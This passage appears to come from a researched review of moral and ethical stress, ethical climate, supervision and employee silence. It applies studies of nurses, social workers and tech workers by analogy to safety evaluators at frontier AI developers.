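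People who raised concerns described anxiety, depression and isolation. One interviewee spent weeks in bed with serious depression after management dismissed his concern. Several of the most striking accounts come from the engineer in the insurance dispute. He called confronting a client one of the most terrifying moments of his life, and he once vomited in the car park before going in to work. Widder and colleagues make no claim about how common these experiences are.

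Contact with like-minded colleagues helped somewhat. One participant used the employee directory to find people with similar worries and started reading and discussion groups with them. However, some engineers found it harder to object when they liked their boss, and one said that working remotely had helped him because he cared less what his manager thought.

### A toolkit that raised more questions

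Companies and public bodies often try to improve ethical practice by giving technical teams checklists, toolkits and workshops. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) examines how these affect the people who use them. One researcher spent five weeks working alongside two technical teams in a major European city's administration, and joined their meetings online before and after. The researchers held 13 formal interviews and attended 30 team meetings. The paper focuses on a five-person team that had kept using the city's ethics toolkit. These were public employees who built small AI prototypes, which is very different from frontier safety work.

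The toolkit guided teams through workshops in which they rated a project against the city's values, listed its risks and thought of ways to reduce them. Nadine, a data scientist, became her team's "Ethics Owner" and turned ideas from the workshops into tasks that colleagues could pick up in their normal three-week planning cycle. She took the responsibility seriously but disliked the title, saying "it is just too much on my shoulder". Her colleagues eased the burden by reviewing each other's work and talking openly about their doubts.

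The team had less help with problems that reached beyond it. In one project they built a model to measure the width of pavements for wheelchair users, then realised that officials could use it to fine people for badly parked bicycles. In another, Nadine worried that an app routing wheelchair users around obstacles might make the city less likely to remove the obstacles. The team could discuss these problems at length, but managers and politicians had the power to settle them.

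Rattay and colleagues call the team's anxiety and frustration "moral stress", a term from management research for the unrest people feel when they are unsure whether they can meet their moral obligations. The term is broader than moral distress in the narrow sense. The team's doubts about whether it had been right to build the pavement model are closer to distress from uncertainty. Their frustration over decisions that only managers could make is closer to ethical stress.

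The study cannot establish that the toolkit caused the stress, though it's plausible that people who learn to look for ethical problems find more of them, and feel worse if they cannot fix them. The team had known the city's principles for about six months when the fieldwork began, so the researchers had no earlier period for comparison. They also applied the label "moral stress" themselves while analysing their notes, although participants commented on drafts of the paper. More stress is not necessarily a reason to drop the toolkit, because the team used it to push for changes to its projects. A manager who introduces something similar might do better to decide in advance who will act on the problems staff find.

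*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on bias in AI, reports a related feeling called "ethical fatigue" and connects it with responsibility spread so widely that nobody quite holds it. One developer described being only one piece of the puzzle, with fairness depending on what the company valued. The dissertation's evidence on stress is slight. It gives the number of interviewees as nine in some places and eleven in another, while its table of participants lists ten. Six of those ten are founders or consultants, and a founder may have no manager to overrule her. Ethical fatigue is a recognisable state of mind, but one dissertation with an uncertain sample cannot show that it is common among AI staff.

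### Which constraints recur

The studies cover different workplaces, so a constraint that appears in several of them is less likely to be a peculiarity of one employer.

| Constraint | Main sources | Support from other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Deng and colleagues, Ali and colleagues, Rattay and colleagues, Malone-Gawu | Strong, including studies from 2024 and 2025 |
| Missing authority | Ali and colleagues, Widder and colleagues, Rattay and colleagues | Strong; newer review boards often lack clear authority too |
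| Product metrics | Ali and colleagues, Malone-Gawu | Moderate; some companies now reward documentation |
| Risk to one's job or career | Ali and colleagues, Widder and colleagues | Moderate; later studies report pushback from leaders more than dismissal |
| Reorganisations | Ali and colleagues | Weak; other studies report insecure jobs, which is a different problem |

The finding about time pressure has the best support. The review probably counts the interviews by Ali and colleagues among its 161 studies, so its total does not independently confirm their findings. The later studies it cites are better confirmation. In two of them, from 2024 and 2025, participants said that unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias. OpenAI's testers made much the same complaint before the launch of GPT-4o.

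The finding about reorganisations depends mainly on one study, and its most vivid example comes from an intern's summer. OpenAI has also reorganised its safety teams repeatedly, so the problem could well exist there, but news reports of reorganisations seldom cover whether evaluators lost the only manager who listened to them.

The city team is an exception on personal risk. Its members had supportive colleagues and an employer that wanted them to think about ethics. They were still anxious and frustrated, but over uncertainty and a lack of authority rather than fear of dismissal. If that holds elsewhere, protecting staff from retaliation would remove one cause of stress but leave much of it in place.

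### Who took part

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Four participants refused to be recorded. The people with the most to lose may therefore be missing, in which case the interviews understate how risky the work feels.

Widder and colleagues had the opposite problem, because they invited engineers who had concerns. Their 115 replies therefore can't show whether one engineer in ten has such concerns or nine in ten do. Both studies show well what can happen to a person who objects, but a manager can't use them to estimate how many of her staff are in that position.

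Interviews also give only one side of a dispute. The client who refused to change the insurance software may have had a reason the engineer never heard, or may have just wanted the job finished. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that people may present themselves favourably or remember events differently once they know how things turned out. Someone who resigned over a disagreement has a particular reason to remember it as clear-cut.

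None of these researchers measured ethical stress with a validated scale. They relied on interviews, open survey questions and observation, which suit a subject that nobody has mapped yet. As a result, their findings can't be compared with those for the nurses who filled in moral distress questionnaires or for Fenton's social workers. They also don't show whether stress among AI staff rose or fell between the 2022 and 2025 interviews.

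### The gap on frontier safety staff

Deng and colleagues searched for terms including "safety" and "red teaming", but most of the studies they found concerned predictive systems or older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI. They found far more research on people who test hiring tools than on people who test frontier models. They call for research inside frontier laboratories, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the speed and stakes of the work there may create distinct problems. The review covers peer-reviewed research up to August 2025, so it leaves out informal surveys and later work.

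Some of the findings about fairness staff probably also apply to evaluators at frontier developers. Launch dates limit testing there too, and leaders can reject evaluators' advice. Uncertainty is likely to be a bigger part of the stress for frontier evaluators, because the harm they fear is harder to demonstrate than bias in a hiring tool. A survey of fairness staff would tend to miss this distress.

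Frontier developers also say publicly that advanced AI could be very dangerous, so their safety staff probably meet few directors like Siva, who denied there was a problem. This could make the job easier, because staff don't have to explain why safety matters. It could also make being overruled harder to accept, because a manager who agrees about the danger and releases the model anyway cannot be excused as ignorant. Interviews with evaluators after a disputed launch could show which effect is stronger.

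Such interviews would be difficult to arrange because there are few frontier developers and some of their safety teams are small. If a study gave a participant's employer, speciality and length of service, colleagues might quickly identify them. Researchers could combine answers from several companies and include people who have left, but they would then lose detail about how the companies differ. Deng and colleagues recommend long-term observation, including by researchers who work inside a company. The company would have to let these researchers in, and an evaluator who fears retaliation may not want to confide in someone who is there with management's permission.

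## How ethical climate and supervision affect stress and turnover

Two evaluators who lose the same argument about a launch could feel very different a month later, partly because their workplaces treat people who object differently. One influence is the ethical climate, meaning employees' shared perception of what their organisation considers right conduct and how it handles ethical problems. Another is supervision, the regular guidance a worker gets from a more senior colleague, including on hard ethical decisions. The evidence on both comes from nurses, doctors, social workers and employees of ordinary companies, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

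### Nine possible climates and five common ones

Bart Victor and John Cullen set out the best-known theory of ethical climate in 1987 and 1988. They classified climates by the criterion people use to decide what is right and by the level at which they apply it. The criteria come from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, as Wnuk, Czerw and colleagues (2025), in *The Polish version of the Ethical Climate Questionnaire*, explain. Egoism means pursuing self-interest, benevolence means serving the interests of as many people as possible, and principle means keeping to general standards. The level can be individual (the employee's own beliefs), local (the company) or "cosmopolitan" (something outside both, such as a professional association). Eddy, Proctor and Seifert, in *The Relationship between Corporate Ethical Climate and Employee Attitudes*, give the nine combinations these names:

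| Level | Egoism | Benevolence | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Self-interest | Friendship | Personal morality |
| Local | Company profit | Team interest | The company's own rules |
| Cosmopolitan | Efficiency | Social responsibility | Law and the codes of a profession |

When researchers analyse employees' answers, they usually find five climates rather than nine. Self-interest and company profit merge into an "instrumental" climate, while friendship and team interest merge into a "caring" one. The three climates based on principle stay separate, as "independence", "rules" and "law and code".

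Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model gives hackers real help, and asks for a two-week delay. In an instrumental climate, her colleagues would mostly ask how the delay would hurt the company or themselves. In a caring climate, her manager might ask how she is coping, and worry about the engineers who have given up their weekends for the launch. In an independence climate, her manager would tell her to follow her conscience and would accept it if she refused to sign the report. In a rules climate, everyone would look up the threshold in the company's safety framework, and the launch would go ahead if the result fell below it. In a law-and-code climate, they would check what the law requires and what the security profession considers acceptable.

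A company could score well on caring climate by being very kind to its staff while taking large risks with everyone else, because typical caring items in Victor and Cullen's questionnaire concern the good of everyone in the company. One item covers whether employees are expected to do what is right for customers and the public, but among 434 Polish employees, the answers to it were almost unrelated to the answers to the other caring items. Its loading, a measure of how closely an item goes with the rest of its group, was −0.004, and Wnuk and colleagues dropped it along with five others.

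Safety staff at frontier developers mostly worry about people outside the company. Of the nine climates in the grid, social responsibility is the closest to a mission of benefiting humanity, but Eddy and colleagues report that later research found no support for it as a separate climate. They also describe an exception, a survey of 1,200 Turkish telecoms staff and managers that found all nine. Surveys of AI developers should probably keep the questions about the public and check whether the answers form a separate group.

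An organisation can have several ethical climates at once. In the Polish sample, scores for rules and for law and code had a correlation (r) of 0.72, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Employees who saw their company as strict about one usually saw it as strict about the other. Climates can also differ between parts of an organisation. *Perceptions of Ethical Climate and Research Pressures in Different Faculties*, a survey at the University of Split in Croatia, found that staff in engineering and the humanities saw laws and professional codes as dominant, while those in medicine saw self-interest as dominant. An AI developer's safety and product teams could differ as much, in which case a company-wide average would not describe either team accurately.

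### Climates, satisfaction and plans to leave

In their summary of earlier research, Wnuk and colleagues link caring climates to job satisfaction and commitment, and instrumental climates to burnout and turnover intention (a stated wish or plan to leave). Eddy and colleagues found a similar pattern for job satisfaction among 87 people recruited through the alumni of a small American college. Satisfaction correlated at 0.54 with a caring climate and at −0.44 with an instrumental one. Its correlations with rules climates (0.15) and law-and-code climates (0.08) were not significant.

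The evidence on rules is mixed among nurses too. *Hospital Ethical Climate and Job Satisfaction among Nurses* (Ozdoba, Dziurka and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 15 studies. One found that a rules climate went with lower satisfaction, and another found that it went with higher satisfaction, apparently because rules removed ambiguity about ethical problems. Both effects are plausible at an AI developer. A written threshold helps an evaluator whose result crosses it, because she can point to the document instead of persuading anyone. If she is worried about a danger that the framework doesn't list, her manager can use the same document as a reason not to pursue it.

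Findings on plans to leave are less consistent than those on satisfaction. Eddy and colleagues cite a survey of 250 Taiwanese bank clerks in which a better ethical climate was associated with less desire to leave. They also cite a survey of 152 salespeople at 26 firms in the southern United States, where researchers expected the same relationship but did not find it. One of the nursing studies reviewed by Ozdoba and colleagues found no significant link either. A good climate therefore doesn't guarantee that people will want to stay, and the exceptions include workers in commercial firms, who are in some ways more like AI staff than nurses are.

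### A risk-averse agency in Scotland

Fenton surveyed 100 social workers in four of Scotland's 32 local authorities, chosen for convenience and covering both rural and urban areas. The survey measured each agency's approach to risk, its ethical climate and its way of working with people who have offended. Workers who saw their agency as more risk-averse reported more ethical stress, with a strong correlation of 0.717.

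The three features overlap, so Fenton used multiple regression to estimate how each relates to stress when the others are held constant. Fenton and Kelly report that risk aversion had the largest standardised coefficient of the three, 0.341. If two workers rated their agencies equally on the other features, but one rated hers one standard deviation higher on risk aversion, the model would predict about a third of a standard deviation more ethical stress for her. The original correlation of 0.717 was larger because risk-averse agencies also tended to score badly on the other features.

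*Ethical stress in Scottish criminal justice social work* found that workers who saw their ethical climate as less based on values also had more ethical stress. Workers accepted that public protection came first, but they found the emphasis on it stressful when the climate also stopped them from doing extra work to help the people they supervised. Stress levels and perceptions of the climate differed between the four authorities, but approaches to risk did not, probably because national government shaped them everywhere. Local managers therefore seem to have had some room to make the job more or less stressful under the same national policy. Similarly, a manager at an AI developer may be unable to change the launch date but still able to let an evaluator spend a day following up an odd result after she finishes the required tests.

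Fenton and Kelly use "risk-averse" to describe an agency that fears blame and relies on procedures to show that it was diligent. One social worker complained of constantly hearing about "defensible decisions". The term could mislead readers who think of AI, because safety staff usually want their employers to take fewer risks. An AI company that was risk-averse in this sense could still be reckless with its models. It would protect itself first, for example by telling evaluators to keep their doubts out of written reports in case a court later asks for them.

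Fenton and Kelly treat the correlation of 0.717 as a sign that the questionnaire was valid, but it could also mean that some of the questions are too alike. The ethical stress items include stress from following procedures that do not feel right, and a risk-averse agency has a lot of procedures. If so, the link between a defensive employer and stressed workers is weaker than the correlation suggests, though probably still real.

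### Hospital surveys

Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 1,215 nurses and social workers in the United States about ethics at work. Nearly two-thirds said they faced ethical issues they could not control, and nearly a quarter had received no ethics training, as Penn Today reported. Only 58 per cent said that nurses and physicians respected each other, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Penn Researcher Identifies "Moral Stress"*. On average, respondents rated their ethical climate as roughly neutral. Ulrich recommended spending more on ethics resources and giving nurses and social workers more respect in ethical decisions, in the hope that fewer would leave.

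Silverman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical decision-making climate, moral distress, and intention to leave among ICU professionals*, surveyed 151 nurses and 55 physicians working in intensive care at one university hospital in Baltimore between May and August 2021. Participants completed a 32-item questionnaire about how staff make decisions, especially about dying patients, and the MMD-HP, the standard measure of moral distress. To measure intention to leave, the researchers asked how far participants agreed with a single statement, "I have thoughts about leaving my current position/job."

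Kim, Kim and Oh (2023), in *Impact of ethical climate, moral distress, and moral sensitivity on turnover intention*, studied dialysis nurses at 11 South Korean hospitals. They invited 148 nurses, received 130 questionnaires and could use 123. The study found that nurses who reported a better ethical climate were less inclined to leave, and those who reported more moral distress were more inclined to.

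| Study | What the researchers compared | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silverman and colleagues | Ethical climate and moral distress | −0.58 | 34% |
| Silverman and colleagues | Moral distress and thoughts of leaving | 0.52 | 27% |
| Silverman and colleagues | Ethical climate and thoughts of leaving | −0.50 | 25% |
| Kim and colleagues | Ethical climate and turnover intention | −0.55 | 30% |
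| Kim and colleagues | Moral distress and turnover intention | 0.46 | 21% |

In Baltimore, the correlation between moral distress and thoughts of leaving was 0.52. Squaring that gives 0.27, so distress accounts statistically for about 27 per cent of the variation in how much people think of leaving. The rest goes with other things, which might include pay, family or the commute. If both scores followed a normal distribution, about 67 of every 100 people with above-average distress would also think of leaving more than average. That is a strong relationship by the standards of workplace surveys, but a manager who used distress scores to guess which employees wanted to leave would often be wrong.

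If a poor climate were linked to thoughts of leaving only because it causes distress, the correlation between climate and thoughts of leaving should be about −0.30 (−0.58 × 0.52), but the Baltimore figure was −0.50. Some people may therefore want to leave a workplace with a poor climate without feeling much moral distress, perhaps because they find it unpleasant or expect it to get worse.

Physicians in Baltimore rated the ethical climate at an average of 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the nurses who worked with them rated it at 3.30. Silverman and colleagues sorted the answers into four types of climate, and 31 per cent of nurses fell into the "poor" type, compared with 11 per cent of physicians. People with more say in decisions may sincerely believe that everyone is free to speak. If the same is true at AI developers, executives' impressions are a poor guide to what evaluators think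 of the climate.

The Korean results show that staff can trust their peers and managers and still want to leave. The nurses gave their peers an average of 4.20 out of 5 and their managers 4.13, but the hospital only 3.35. In the final regression, moral distress over physicians' conduct and poor scores for the hospital and the manager each independently predicted turnover intention, and together they explained about 35 per cent of its variation. Kim and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.01 between turnover intention and moral sensitivity, which is roughly how alert a nurse is to ethical problems. This is some evidence against the idea that people who want to leave are simply more scrupulous than their colleagues.

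### Cause, mood and actual departures

People answered these surveys only once, so the results cannot show whether the poor climate or the wish to leave came first. A poor climate may cause distress, which makes people want to leave. But someone who has already decided to leave may need to believe the place is bad to feel comfortable leaving. An evaluator with an offer from another company might describe last month's launch more harshly than she would have before the offer.

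A person's general mood could also affect all their answers. If mood had a correlation of 0.7 with each of the ratings of climate, distress and wish to leave, it would produce correlations of about 0.5 (0.7 × 0.7) between those ratings, even if none of them affected the others. The Baltimore survey took place during the pandemic, a few months after a peak in hospital admissions, so respondents had many reasons to be in a bad mood.

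The questions in the two surveys also overlap. The MMD-HP covers having no voice and poor communication in the team, and the climate questionnaire covers open communication and nurses' involvement in decisions. A nurse whom physicians regularly ignore will score badly on both. This overlap would inflate the correlation of −0.58.

None of these correlations shows how often people who want to leave actually resign. The Korean nurses' turnover intention averaged 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5, above the midpoint, yet they had worked in their current units for an average of 6.65 years, so some of them must have felt like leaving for a long time. Surveys of current staff also miss everyone who has already left.

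A better study would measure the ethical climate in January, distress in April and departures over the following year. It could also ask half of each team about the climate and the other half about distress, so that one person's mood could not affect both measures. This would be hard at an AI developer with a safety team of ten, because only one or two people might leave in a year.

### How supervision can help

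Reflective supervision gives a worker regular time to think about her cases with someone more experienced. If an evaluator brought up a rushed launch, her supervisor would ask what happened, what she thought was right and why. Answering may help her separate what the tests showed from what she feared. They would then work out what stopped her from doing what she thought was right and whether anyone could remove the obstacle. If the supervisor could, he might ask the head of the department for more time, which could reduce the disjuncture between what she thinks is right and what she is able to do. If nobody could remove the obstacle, the conversation might still ease her guilt.

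McAuliffe (2005), in *I'm Still Standing*, interviewed 30 social workers in Australia who had faced an ethical dilemma in front-line work, 20 of them by email over six months. At least three resigned directly because of accumulated stress and illness. All three lacked support from their supervisors, got on badly with colleagues and had little support from their families. Another worker stayed despite severe emotional and physical problems, and McAuliffe attributes this to strong support from colleagues and people outside work. In the longer term, four participants gave up direct work with clients and another four left their workplaces. They too had received little support from supervisors or colleagues.

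McAuliffe's study covers actual resignations, which the hospital surveys do not. But support at work coincided with support at home in her three clearest cases, so good supervision alone might not have kept those people in their jobs. They were also relying on memory, and someone who resigned unhappily may remember her supervisor as less helpful than he was.

In *The Effect of Ethical Leadership on Nurse Bullying, Burnout, and Turnover Intentions*, Lambert, Brown and colleagues (2024) surveyed 216 American nurses and found a strong link between how ethical nurses thought their leaders were and how much they intended to stay, with a coefficient of 0.62. The coefficient for burnout was −0.18. The difference does not show that ethical leadership matters three times as much as burnout, because nurses who want to stay may also think better of their bosses. Together with the separate effect of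 managers in Korea, though, the result suggests that an immediate superior matters even when the wider organisation stays the same.

### When supervision adds to stress

Researchers who spent 15 months observing social work teams at two sites in England found that supervision was sometimes a source of stress itself. It worked best where managers were easy to reach, people could speak openly and there was regular time for long conversations about current cases. Some office designs made this harder, and one of the sites used hot-desking. AI staff who mostly talk to their managers through short messages and weekly status calls may have the same problem.

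Two of McAuliffe's participants went on to manage other social workers and drew opposite lessons from their experiences. Ruth said she had learned from negative example. She kept regular appointments, did what she had promised and took seriously anything her staff raised. Julie, who had suffered from insomnia for six months, described herself as still in a "siege mentality". She documented everything and made sure her workers followed every procedure so that nobody could criticise her, and she called herself an Attila the Hun towards them. Her staff may not have wanted to tell her about their doubts.

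Supervision can become a way for the employer to manage risk. An evaluator's manager might spend their weekly meeting checking that every required test has a result and a signature. These checks are necessary, since a missing test is a real problem. But if they take up the whole meeting, the evaluator has no chance to say that she thinks the tests are the wrong ones. The company can later show that it supervised her, although nobody heard her concern.

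Requiring staff to reflect is not a solution by itself. Fenton and Kelly describe a study of teachers who had to do reflective activities under fairly rigid rules. The teachers felt strong discomfort when the procedure kept them from doing what felt right. An evaluator who had to fill in a form about her ethical feelings after each launch might reasonably feel the same, especially if she didn't know who would read it. If doubts she expressed in confidence reappeared in a performance review, she would probably stop expressing them.

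### Case discussions and ethics consultation

Hospitals have developed other ways to talk about hard cases. In moral case deliberation, a trained facilitator guides a group of colleagues through a real case that one of them has faced. That person describes what happened, the others ask questions until they understand it, and each then explains what they would have done and why. The group may agree on a next step but does not have to. Ethics consultation is more like getting expert advice, in that a nurse, doctor or relative brings a current case to an ethics consultant or committee, who talk to the people involved and usually recommend what to do.

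Both seem best suited to people who are unsure what is right, as McCarthy and Monteverde's argument implies. An evaluator with ambiguous results might find it very useful to hear how six colleagues would weigh them. A discussion could make things worse for someone who is sure what is right but blocked from doing it, because her colleagues might agree with her and still be unable to change the decision, much as happened in the city team that Rattay and colleagues studied. Inviting somebody with authority over the release would help, though the others might then speak less freely.

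People also have to dare to ask for help. *Does fear of retaliation deter requests for ethics consultation?* (2008) followed up reports that some health workers feared punishment for requesting a consultation. The study surveyed nurses and social workers in four American states and built a seven-point index of how likely they thought retaliation was. This fear matters when a company evaluates its own ethics service, because a service that gets no requests may be unneeded, or people may be afraid to use it.

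Correlations between ethical climate and job satisfaction are weak evidence of which remedies work. The 15 nursing studies that Ozdoba and colleagues reviewed found that satisfied nurses tended to report better climates. They proposed improving the climate through reward schemes, training, workshops and periodic counselling, but all were descriptive, and none tested whether these measures made nurses more satisfied.

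A large developer with, say, eight evaluation teams could test whether monthly case discussions reduce ethical stress by choosing four teams at random to begin them now and having the other four begin six months later. Comparing the two groups before the later start would give a rough estimate of the effect, although eight teams are too few for a precise one. The company should also record what happened to the concerns that people raised. If stress fell while valid concerns went unanswered, people might only have learned to live with a bad process.

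### Supervisors who share the deadline

An evaluator's supervisor at an AI laboratory is usually a line manager, who may have personally promised the launch date and probably owns shares whose value could depend on it. The manager also decides the evaluator's pay and promotion. Even an honest manager who has told executives that one week is enough for an evaluation will find it awkward to hear that it isn't, and the evaluator will probably notice.

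Yet the line manager is often the person best able to change something. The preparedness team's representative, for example, agreed the fallback plan for GPT-4o with OpenAI's executives. Someone outside the launch could have listened to the testers' complaints but probably couldn't have arranged that plan. Staff can talk more safely with a supervisor from outside the chain of command, but the manager can provide time, staff and access to decision-makers.

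The obvious solution is to give evaluators both a line manager and a separate supervisor. A senior safety researcher from another department could meet them every fortnight, with a written promise that what they say will not reach their managers except in an emergency. Line managers would remain responsible for the schedule. The supervisor would still work for the company and might hold the same shares, so this would reduce the conflict of interest without removing it. The supervisor would also need permission to see test results, because it is hard to discuss whether a model is dangerous with someone who doesn't know what it did. Someone from outside the company would be more independent, but confidentiality would be a bigger obstacle. Neither arrangement would replace the reporting channels that some laws require.

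The hospital findings probably carry over best where they concern respect, access and voice. Evaluators, like nurses, do skilled work and then depend on someone else's decision, so being ignored probably distresses both. The size of the correlations is much less likely to carry over, especially for plans to leave. A nurse who resigns can usually find similar work at another hospital, whereas someone who evaluates frontier models has only a few possible employers and may think they all have the same faults. She may also believe her leaving would make the next model less safe. Either belief could keep her in a job that causes her great distress.

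### When a team reports little stress

Low ethical stress in a safety team could mean that the climate is good, with managers who give people enough time, discuss disagreements openly and sometimes change their plans. It could also mean that the staff agree with the company about how much risk is acceptable, perhaps because it hired people who already did. Or they may once have objected to rushed tests and then got used to them. A manager can't tell from a single stress score which of these is true of her team.

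The MMD-HP multiplies frequency by distress, so a team that never has its tests cut short and a team that no longer minds would both score 0 on that item. Looking at the two ratings separately would distinguish them, because the second team would report frequent cuts and no distress. It would be harder to tell a team that has stopped minding from one that never minded. Asking people to defend the short schedules might help, since someone who agrees with them should be able to explain why a week of testing is enough. Following the same people over several launches would be better, because the distress of people who are habituating should fall while the cuts continue.

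Comparing new staff with experienced ones is less reliable. If people get used to bad practice, newcomers should be the most distressed, but Fenton found the opposite among social workers. A team could therefore become calmer because experienced members left and their replacements had never known a slower schedule.

The division of work can also keep stress low. Fenton and Kelly draw on the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who argued that when an organisation splits a process into small tasks, people care about doing their own task well and feel detached from the final result. Someone who runs only the biology tests on a model can go home satisfied that she did them well. She may never ask whether the company should release the model, because only the people who make that decision have that question as part of their job.

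## Why staff with concerns stay silent

A safety team may also look calm because people keep their concerns to themselves. The main theories of silence come from studies of ordinary companies, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy. The direct evidence from frontier AI staff is mostly open letters and public posts, which come from people who did speak.

### How a company goes quiet

Morrison and Milliken (2000) set out to explain in *Organizational silence* why most of an organisation's employees might withhold their concerns. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account, they put much of the blame on managers. Many managers fear criticism, especially from subordinates. Some also believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. These managers leave staff out of decisions and rarely ask what they think. When someone objects,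 they look for a personal motive. At an AI developer, such a manager might decide that an evaluator who wants another week of tests is only protecting her reputation.

Employees then judge together whether it is safe to speak, often from second-hand stories, and may overestimate the danger. Morrison and Milliken give the example of someone who voices dissent and soon misses a promotion. Colleagues may decide that the dissent was the reason, even if it wasn't. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers could have the same effect on an evaluator who heard only rumours about it, whatever the real reasons were.

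Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. Most of the 34 believed that colleagues knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it too. The most common fear was of getting a label such as "troublemaker" (30 per cent), followed by damage to relationships (27.5 per cent), futility (25 per cent), retaliation such as losing a job or promotion (22.5 per cent) and harm to somebody else (20 per cent). Each fear was mentioned by only one person fewer than the one before it, so the order could easily change in another sample. A company's promise not to dismiss anyone for speaking up addresses only the fear of retaliation.

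### Giving up, fear and protecting others

*Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) classifies silence by motive. Acquiescent silence comes from having given up on changing anything. An evaluator who asked for more time before three launches and never got it might not ask before the fourth. Defensive silence comes from fear. A researcher who finds a gap in the monitoring of a new model might say nothing because the executive who approved the monitoring also decides whether she is promoted.

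Prosocial silence is meant to protect other people. An engineer might not mention that a safety filter failed because the friend who built it has a performance review soon. This motive can also justify silence. If an evaluator discovers how to make a model give useful instructions for a weapon, she should tell the people who can fix it and keep the details from everyone else.

*Do I Hear the Whistle…?* adds opportunistic silence, which means withholding information for one's own advantage. Someone whose shares will rise in value if a launch succeeds has an obvious reason to stay silent.

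A manager can't tell these motives apart by watching a meeting in which nobody objects, and the easiest mistake is to assume that everyone agrees. Van Dyne and colleagues predict that observers will misjudge people's reasons for silence more often than their reasons for speaking.

### A calculation for speaking up

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by its probability. In a simple version, she speaks if:

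chance of changing the decision × harm avoided > chance of retaliation × its cost

Suppose an evaluator thinks a launch should be delayed. She rates the harm that a delay would prevent and the loss of her job at 100 points each. The table shows what she would do under different conditions.

| Situation | Chance of changing the decision | Expected benefit | Chance of retaliation | Expected cost | Result |
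|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futility | 1% | 1 | 10% | 10 | Silent |
| Futility, with better job protection | 1% | 1 | 5% | 5 | Silent |
| Futility, with a hearing before the decision-maker | 20% | 20 | 10% | 10 | Speaks |
| Fear | 20% | 20 | 40% | 40 | Silent |
| Fear, with a more receptive decision-maker | 30% | 30 | 40% | 40 | Silent |
| Fear, with better job protection | 20% | 20 | 10% | 10 | Speaks |

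If her job were perfectly protected, she would speak even in the first situation, because she would have nothing to lose. But she would still have only a 1 per cent chance of changing the decision. A company could therefore receive many more reports through its hotline and keep making the same decisions.

Some evidence supports treating futility and fear separately. In *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan combined the results of earlier studies and found that a sense of having an impact was more strongly related to voice. Psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without being punished, was more strongly related to silence. They treat voice and silence as independent. For example, an evaluator might complain about the test schedule every week but never mention that she thinks the company should not build the model.

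When the feared harm is very large, the calculation can justify speaking even if it is unlikely to work. An evaluator who sees a 1 per cent chance that a release will kill a million people would save 100 lives on average by speaking, even if she had only a 1 per cent chance of stopping it. Few people would say that a job is worth more than that. If she still stays quiet, she may not trust her estimate, or she may expect a colleague to speak. She may also care more about her career than the calculation implies she should, or be saving her influence for a more important decision.

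### What the calculation leaves out

An evaluator has a duty to report what she finds. If she leaves out an alarming result because nobody will act on it, she has failed to do her job, even though weighing the consequences may favor silence. An engineer outside the safety team has a weaker duty to report, though he may feel it just as strongly.

Loyalty can lead one person to keep quiet to spare the company embarrassment and another to speak up because she wants the company to deserve her loyalty. Friendship more often keeps people silent. An interviewee in Milliken and colleagues' study liked her boss and didn't want to go over his head, because he would feel that she was "snitching on him". At an AI developer, the person who set an inadequate test schedule may be a friend who has worked through the weekend to meet it.

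Fear can also distort people's judgement of the risks. Milliken and colleagues cite research showing that frightened people more easily remember things that fit their fear, and so may overestimate the danger. Some people may not weigh the risks at all. *A Multi-Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships* points out that the usual remedies for silence assume that employees deliberately consider whether speaking up would work and how risky it would be. A new researcher may instead have learned in an earlier job never to criticise a boss's project in front of others, and follow that rule without thinking about it.

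### Secrecy, expertise and a small job market

Some obstacles to speaking up are greater at AI developers than at most companies. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to deal with those concerns. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

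Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since the details of a dangerous test result could help someone cause harm. But secrecy makes it harder for an employee to find out whether her concerns are mistaken, because she can't show the results to an independent expert.

Few outsiders could judge many of these concerns anyway. A journalist can understand a nurse who says her ward has too few staff. But if an evaluator says a test fails to bring out a model's full abilities, checking her claim may require access to the model, and most people with that access work for the company she is criticising. If a company spokesperson says the test was adequate, the public has little basis for deciding whom to believe.

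A bad reputation is more damaging because there are so few frontier developers. If managers at one company consider an evaluator difficult, managers at the others may hear about it. It isn't known how often this happens. An experienced evaluator could probably find well-paid work elsewhere in technology, but she might lose access to the most capable models, and with it the work she cares about.

### Saving influence for a later decision

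Some people may stay quiet because they think they can do more good by saving their influence for a more important decision. Milliken and colleagues' interviews give this belief some support: interviewees feared that people known for complaining lose others' trust and find it harder to get cooperation. The researchers used these interviews to build a speculative model of how speaking up can reduce a person's influence. If an evaluator objects to every launch, her colleagues may not listen when she finds a much more serious problem.

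Suppose a safety employee could object to a launch now, with a 10 per cent chance of preventing a harm, and she values preventing it at 20 points. Next year she expects another decision, and she values changing that one at 100 points. If she saves her influence, she will have a 15 per cent chance of changing the later decision, but if she objects now, that chance will fall to 10 per cent. Objecting only next year is worth 15 points (0.15 × 100) and objecting both times is worth 12 (0.10 × 20 + 0.10 × 100), so she is right to wait.

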